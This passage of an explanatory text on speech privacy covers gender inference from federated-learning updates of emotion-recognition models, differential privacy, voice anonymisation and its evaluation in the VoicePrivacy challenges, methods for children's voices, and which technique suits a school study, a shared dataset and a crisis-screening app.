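The updates themselves can reveal facts about the phone's owner. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, showed this with an attack designed to guess speakers' gender. They assumed the attacker could see individual updates and knew the model's design, but had none of the private recordings. The attacker trained similar emotion models on public recordings of other people, noted which updates came from men and which from women, and trained a second network to tell them apart. That network then guessed the gender of the private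 speakers from their updates.

The network was right in 70 to 97 per cent of attempts, depending on the recordings, features and training method, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers had already rescaled the features separately for each speaker, which removes differences in average pitch, so the network must have used subtler patterns.

Most of the leak came from the model's first layer. In one test, updates to that layer revealed the speaker's gender 89 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the second layer and 58 per cent for the third. The first layer works directly on the speaker's features, and the larger a feature is, the more training changes the weights attached to it, so the update contains an approximate copy of the features.

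The experiment used small networks and recordings of at most 91 people, with some people's recordings split across several simulated devices, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's products. It still disproved the assumption that an update contains no personal information.

One defence is secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the total of many updates. For example, two phones can agree on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks meaningless, but the random number cancels out in the sum. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues considered such cryptographic methods too slow for systems with many devices. They instead tested adding random noise to each update, which takes less computation.

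### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to state how much protection random noise gives. In the version for data that people alter before sharing, a randomised procedure A has the property if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs S,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S].

No output may be more than e^ε times as likely with one input as with another. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. An output's likelihood may differ between inputs by a factor of up to about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

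Coin tosses are enough to achieve local differential privacy. Suppose each pupil's phone tosses a coin before reporting whether its owner sounded angry that day. On heads, it reports the truth. On tails, it tosses again and reports "angry" for heads and "not angry" for tails. The probability of an "angry" report is 75 per cent for a pupil who sounded angry and 25 per cent for one who didn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the privacy parameter ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A teacher who sees "angry" next to a pupil's name can't conclude much from it.

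The school can still estimate the total. If 200 of 1,000 pupils sounded angry, it should expect 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 800 = 350 "angry" reports. It subtracts the 250 that the coins alone would produce and doubles the remaining 100, which gives 200. The estimate will typically be wrong by about 27 pupils, or by about five in a class of 30, where it is nearly useless. Repeated reports also weaken the protection, because the privacy budgets add up. After ten days the ratio can reach 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049.

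This method hides how each pupil feels but is not meant to hide who they are. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues instead used noise to hide facts about the speaker. With a privacy budget of 1,000, an attacker who saw one model update did much worse at guessing gender, and emotion recognition fell by only 1 to 5 per cent. But an attacker who collected updates from many rounds could infer gender again. With a budget of 10 or less, which adds more noise, the attack failed even with many updates, but emotion recognition became substantially less accurate.

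### Replacing the voice

Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that the speaker is harder to recognise while the speech stays usable. Older methods shift the frequencies that the throat and mouth strengthen, which changes the sound of a voice without any training data. Most newer systems take the speech apart and rebuild it:

1. One network extracts the words, either as text or as vectors that represent speech sounds.
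2. Another program measures the intonation, mainly how pitch rises and falls, and sometimes the loudness and length of each sound.
3. A third network computes a speaker vector, which works like a voiceprint.
4. The system swaps the speaker vector for that of another person or an artificial voice, and a synthesiser produces new speech from the three parts.

Voice anonymisation makes a pupil's "No, it's fine, I'll do it myself" sound as if someone else said it, but keeps the words and much the same tone.

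Intonation is hard to anonymise because it reflects both a speaker's emotion and their identity. A clipped ending may show that a pupil is cross that evening, or it may be how that pupil always talks. To hide such habits, one widely used system multiplies the pitch and energy of each speech sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, but this also makes the emotion harder to recognise.

### How researchers measure whether the speaker is hidden

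Researchers test anonymisation by attacking it. They give speaker recognition software pairs of recordings, and it accepts a pair as coming from the same speaker if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. The invented results below are for ten same-speaker pairs and ten different-speaker pairs.

| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs wrongly rejected | Different-speaker pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
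| 0.4 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.8 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.6, both kinds of mistake have a rate of 20 per cent, so that is the equal error rate. Anonymisation needs a high equal error rate, unlike voice login, which needs a low one. The ideal for anonymisation is 50 per cent, where the attacker does no better than guessing at random.

An equal error rate of 20 per cent offers less protection than it may seem to. Suppose an attacker has recordings of all 1,000 pupils at a school and uses software to compare each with one anonymised message. The software has an 80 per cent chance of accepting the right pupil and will also accept about 200 others. The attacker has probably narrowed 1,000 candidates to about 200, and an accent or a remark about a younger brother can then identify the pupil. At an equal error rate of 40 per cent, the chance of accepting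 the right pupil falls to 60 per cent, and the software accepts about 400 others.

The result also depends on the strength of the attack. The weakest attacker compares the altered message with ordinary recordings. A stronger one first runs those recordings through the same anonymisation system, so that both are altered in the same way. An even stronger one also retrains the recognition software on altered speech. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) therefore defines a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves against it.

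### A mathematical promise for a new voice

An error rate shows only how well anonymisation resists the attacks that somebody has tried. In November 2026 Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested whether differential privacy could give a broader guarantee. Their system transcribes a message and has a text-to-speech program read it aloud in a voice set by a speaker vector of 2,048 numbers. They tested two ways of protecting that vector. One adds random noise to it. The other replaces it with the vector of a donor picked at random from 527 public voices, with donors who sound like the speaker more likely to be picked. A larger privacy budget strengthens that preference.

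Adding noise worked badly. The attackers' error rate stopped rising once the privacy budget fell to about 2,600, and the researchers suspect that below this point the noise mainly broke the speech synthesiser. Near that budget, when both recordings contained the same sentence, an attacker could still confirm 20 to 30 per cent of same-speaker pairs while wrongly accepting only 1 per cent of different-speaker pairs. Some speakers can therefore remain easy to recognise even when the attackers' average error rate is high.

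Donor voices kept the attackers at chance level up to a budget of about 100. Above that, the attackers' error rate eventually fell to about 26 per cent when the system chose a donor separately for each message, because a speaker's messages kept ending up with the same few similar-sounding donors. The error rate stayed near 50 per cent at every budget when the system used one donor for all of a speaker's messages.

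A privacy budget of 100 gives a very weak guarantee, since e^100 is a number with 44 digits. At that level, the failed attacks are better evidence of privacy than the formula, but the researchers didn't test an attacker who retrains on altered speech. Anyone who doesn't need the new voice to resemble the original can choose a donor at random, which uses none of the privacy budget. Donors get no protection, because listeners hear their actual voices.

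Emotion recognition was the only task in the study that got meaningfully worse. Speech recognition stayed accurate, and the performance of software that interprets spoken commands changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. As the added noise increased, anger, happiness and sadness became harder to recognise while neutral speech became easier, so the speech was losing its expression.

With donor voices, emotion scores hardly changed as the budget varied. The synthesiser received only the words and the donor's voice, so it could not reproduce the speaker's original intonation at any budget. The stable scores therefore don't show that the synthesised speech kept the speaker's tone.

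Voice anonymisation leaves the spoken words unchanged. If a pupil's message mentions a teacher's name and last night's match, changing the voice will do little to hide the pupil's identity from classmates.

### A contest that rewards keeping the emotion

The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a series of contests in which teams build anonymisation systems and the organisers attack them. The third edition, in 2024, was the first to require systems to preserve emotion, partly because call centres may want outside firms to analyse customers' moods without learning who the customers are. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report results for 36 systems from 13 teams.

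The organisers measured emotion as average recall over four emotions, so guessing would score 25 per cent. They measured intelligibility by word error rate, which is the number of words that speech recognition software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If the software gets one of the seven words wrong in "No, it's fine, I'll do it myself", the rate is 14 per cent.

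| Speech | Equal error rate | Emotion recall | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.6% | 71% | 1.9% |
| Transcribed and read aloud by software | 49.5% | 31% | 3.8% |
| Random choice, for each clip, between that method and a voice swap | 41% | 47% | 3.2% |
| Blend of several voices, with the emotion measured separately and added back | 34.5% | 61% | 2.4% |

Only six of the 36 systems reached an equal error rate of 40 per cent. Of those that also followed all the rules, the random-choice system in the third row kept the most emotion. It used the voice swap for 40 per cent of clips, and that method was weak when used alone, so the speakers in those clips probably had much less protection than the system's average.

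Sadness was the hardest emotion to preserve. For five systems, including the one that transcribed speech and read the transcript aloud, the emotion recogniser identified almost none of the sad clips as sad.

The contest aimed to preserve emotion, so a perfect entry would leave the speaker's emotion fully recognisable. Tomashenko and colleagues note that preserving emotion is generally considered compatible with the GDPR if nobody can link it to the individual and it reveals no sensitive health information. A call centre that removes names before sharing its recordings might meet those conditions. The homework app wouldn't, because it files the message under the pupil's account, so an angry "No, it's fine" would still be a record of that pupil's anger even in a stranger's voice.

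The system in the table that transcribed speech and read it aloud with a synthesiser did badly in the contest because its emotion score was close to chance. For someone who wants to hide the emotion, that score is a success, and it is low because the original intonation never reaches the synthesiser. The words can still reveal the emotion, as the tests on transcripts showed.

### Stronger attackers

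In a later contest for attackers, the privacy scores of four of the systems that had reached 40 per cent fell to around 20 per cent. Tomashenko and colleagues put the new scores above 20 per cent in one passage and below it in another. They also cite other studies in which attackers recognised people by speech rhythm and the length of speech sounds, which many systems leave unchanged.

The next contest began in March 2026 with a stronger attacker, and it still requires systems to preserve emotion. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues report in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* that the organisers' best example system for English scores 21 per cent against this attacker, whereas the same system scored 34 per cent in 2024. Part of the drop may come from a change in the test, which now also compares men's voices with women's.

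Cai and colleagues found in 2024 that their systems could either hide the speaker or keep the emotion, but not both. The system in *EASY* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing both. It separates the speaker's identity first, then the words, and treats most of what is left as emotion. It reached an equal error rate of 45 per cent, an emotion recall of 63 per cent and a word error rate of 2.7 per cent.

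These figures come from the 2024 attack, so they may be too optimistic. When the researchers left out the speaker vector, the equal error rate was only 29 per cent, which suggests that the words and emotion still revealed a good deal about the speaker's identity.

### Children's voices

All these systems were built for adults. Kulkarni, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Voice Privacy*, tried six methods on three collections of children's speech. Five convert every child's voice into an adult's. The table shows a method that rebuilds speech from compressed sound codes, which the researchers thought gave the best balance, and a simpler voice swap.

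| Speakers | Measure | Unaltered | Sound codes | Voice swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Equal error rate | 0.4% | 46% | Not tested |
| | Word error rate | 3% | 7% | Not tested |
| US pupils in grades 3 to 5 | Equal error rate | 5% | 44% | 28% |
| | Word error rate | 13% | 24% | 22% |
| Mandarin speakers aged 11 to 15, speaking English | Equal error rate | 3% | 50% | 28% |
| | Word error rate | 15% | 42% | 31% |
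| Icelandic speakers aged 12 to 16 | Equal error rate | 5% | 33% | 18% |
| | Word error rate | 9% | 69% | 22% |

The sound-code method hid the US pupils' identities about as well as it hid adults', but it made their words much harder to recognise. Its network learned speech sounds from adults, so it probably misidentifies children's sounds and then rebuilds the wrong ones. The Icelandic recordings were also in a language the network had not been trained on. One method had a word error rate of 145 per cent on the youngest Icelandic speakers. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because the recogniser can add words that nobody said.

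The privacy figures are probably too high because the attacker didn't retrain on altered speech, and garbled speech is hard to match to anyone. The Mandarin-speaking group has only ten speakers across two age groups.

Anonymising children's speech with adult voices can make the children sound like adults. Twelve listeners judged about 12 per cent of the original clips to be from adults. For the five methods that use adult voices, the share ranged from 73 to 95 per cent. Such recordings would be of little use for studying how children express sadness. A voice assistant that received the altered speech might also fail to detect that the speaker was a child.

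In *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization* (June 2026), Tushar, Miao and Tong replaced children's voices with artificial child voices drawn from a set of 16. They retrained both the synthesiser and the network that extracts the words on recordings of US pupils. Using artificial voices also avoids the problem of disguising one child with another real child's voice.

| Speakers | Equal error rate, unaltered | Equal error rate, child-to-child | Word error rate, unaltered | Word error rate, adult-trained version | Word error rate, child-to-child |
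|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pupils aged 8 to 11 | 15% | 45% | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| Children aged 7 to 11 with Indian accents | 0% | 41% | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| Mandarin speakers aged 6 to 10 | 4% | 40% | 27% | 42% | 43% |
| Mandarin speakers aged 11 to 15 | 2% | 38% | 12% | 21% | 24% |

Retraining improved intelligibility only slightly for the first two groups and made it a little worse for the Mandarin speakers. The 11-to-15 group lost the most, perhaps because the system had learned from younger children. The greater benefit was that listeners more often heard the altered speech as a child's.

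The equal error rates aren't comparable with those of Kulkarni and colleagues, because the attacker here compared altered speech with unaltered recordings, which is the weakest attack. Neither study measured emotion, but the child-to-child method leaves the pitch curve unchanged, so it probably preserves much of the child's tone, even when the child would rather hide it.

Tushar and colleagues also tried to disguise one speaker in a recording of two. Their software separates the chosen voice from the other, alters it and mixes the two back together. The speaker's identity stayed hidden even when both people talked at once, but the words became harder to make out, most of all when both speakers were children. If the homework app used this method to disguise the pupil's voice in the message, it would leave the voice of the nine-year-old brother in the background unaltered.

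### Choosing a technique for three purposes

In the classroom study of nervousness in Spanish lessons, the researchers already know who the pupils are, so disguising the voices would achieve little and might distort the pitch and pauses they want to measure. They can score the 200 recordings on a laptop with no internet connection, store each score under a random code, and listen to a sample to check the software. They can then delete the audio before the final date on the consent form, unless a pupil has agreed to a further use. If they only wanted to know how many pupils in a large school felt nervous, they could use the coin method and avoid holding anyone's true answer.

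A shared dataset needs stronger protection, because strangers will have years to try to identify the children in it. If outside researchers need only pitch and pauses, the university can release a short list of measurements, as MindTS-MMD did. If they need to hear the tone, artificial child voices are the best available choice, with names cut from the speech and access limited to people who sign an agreement. Before release, the university should try to identify the children using software retrained on the altered speech, and check the results for the worst-protected children as well as the average. It also has to decide whether to give each child one new voice or use a different voice for each clip. Using one voice per child lets researchers test software on children whose recordings weren't used to train it, while changing the voice between clips makes it harder to link a child's recordings.

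A crisis-screening app shouldn't anonymise its users, since somebody has to be able to reach a teenager who may be in danger. Altering the voice before analysis could also remove the sadness that the software is meant to detect. The screening should run on the phone if the model is small enough. The company can improve that model with recordings from study volunteers, which avoids collecting model updates from the phones of teenagers at risk. When the software flags a recording, the phone can send one trained person the teenager's name and a request to call. The recording can stay on the phone for a few days so the teenager can play it to that person or delete it.
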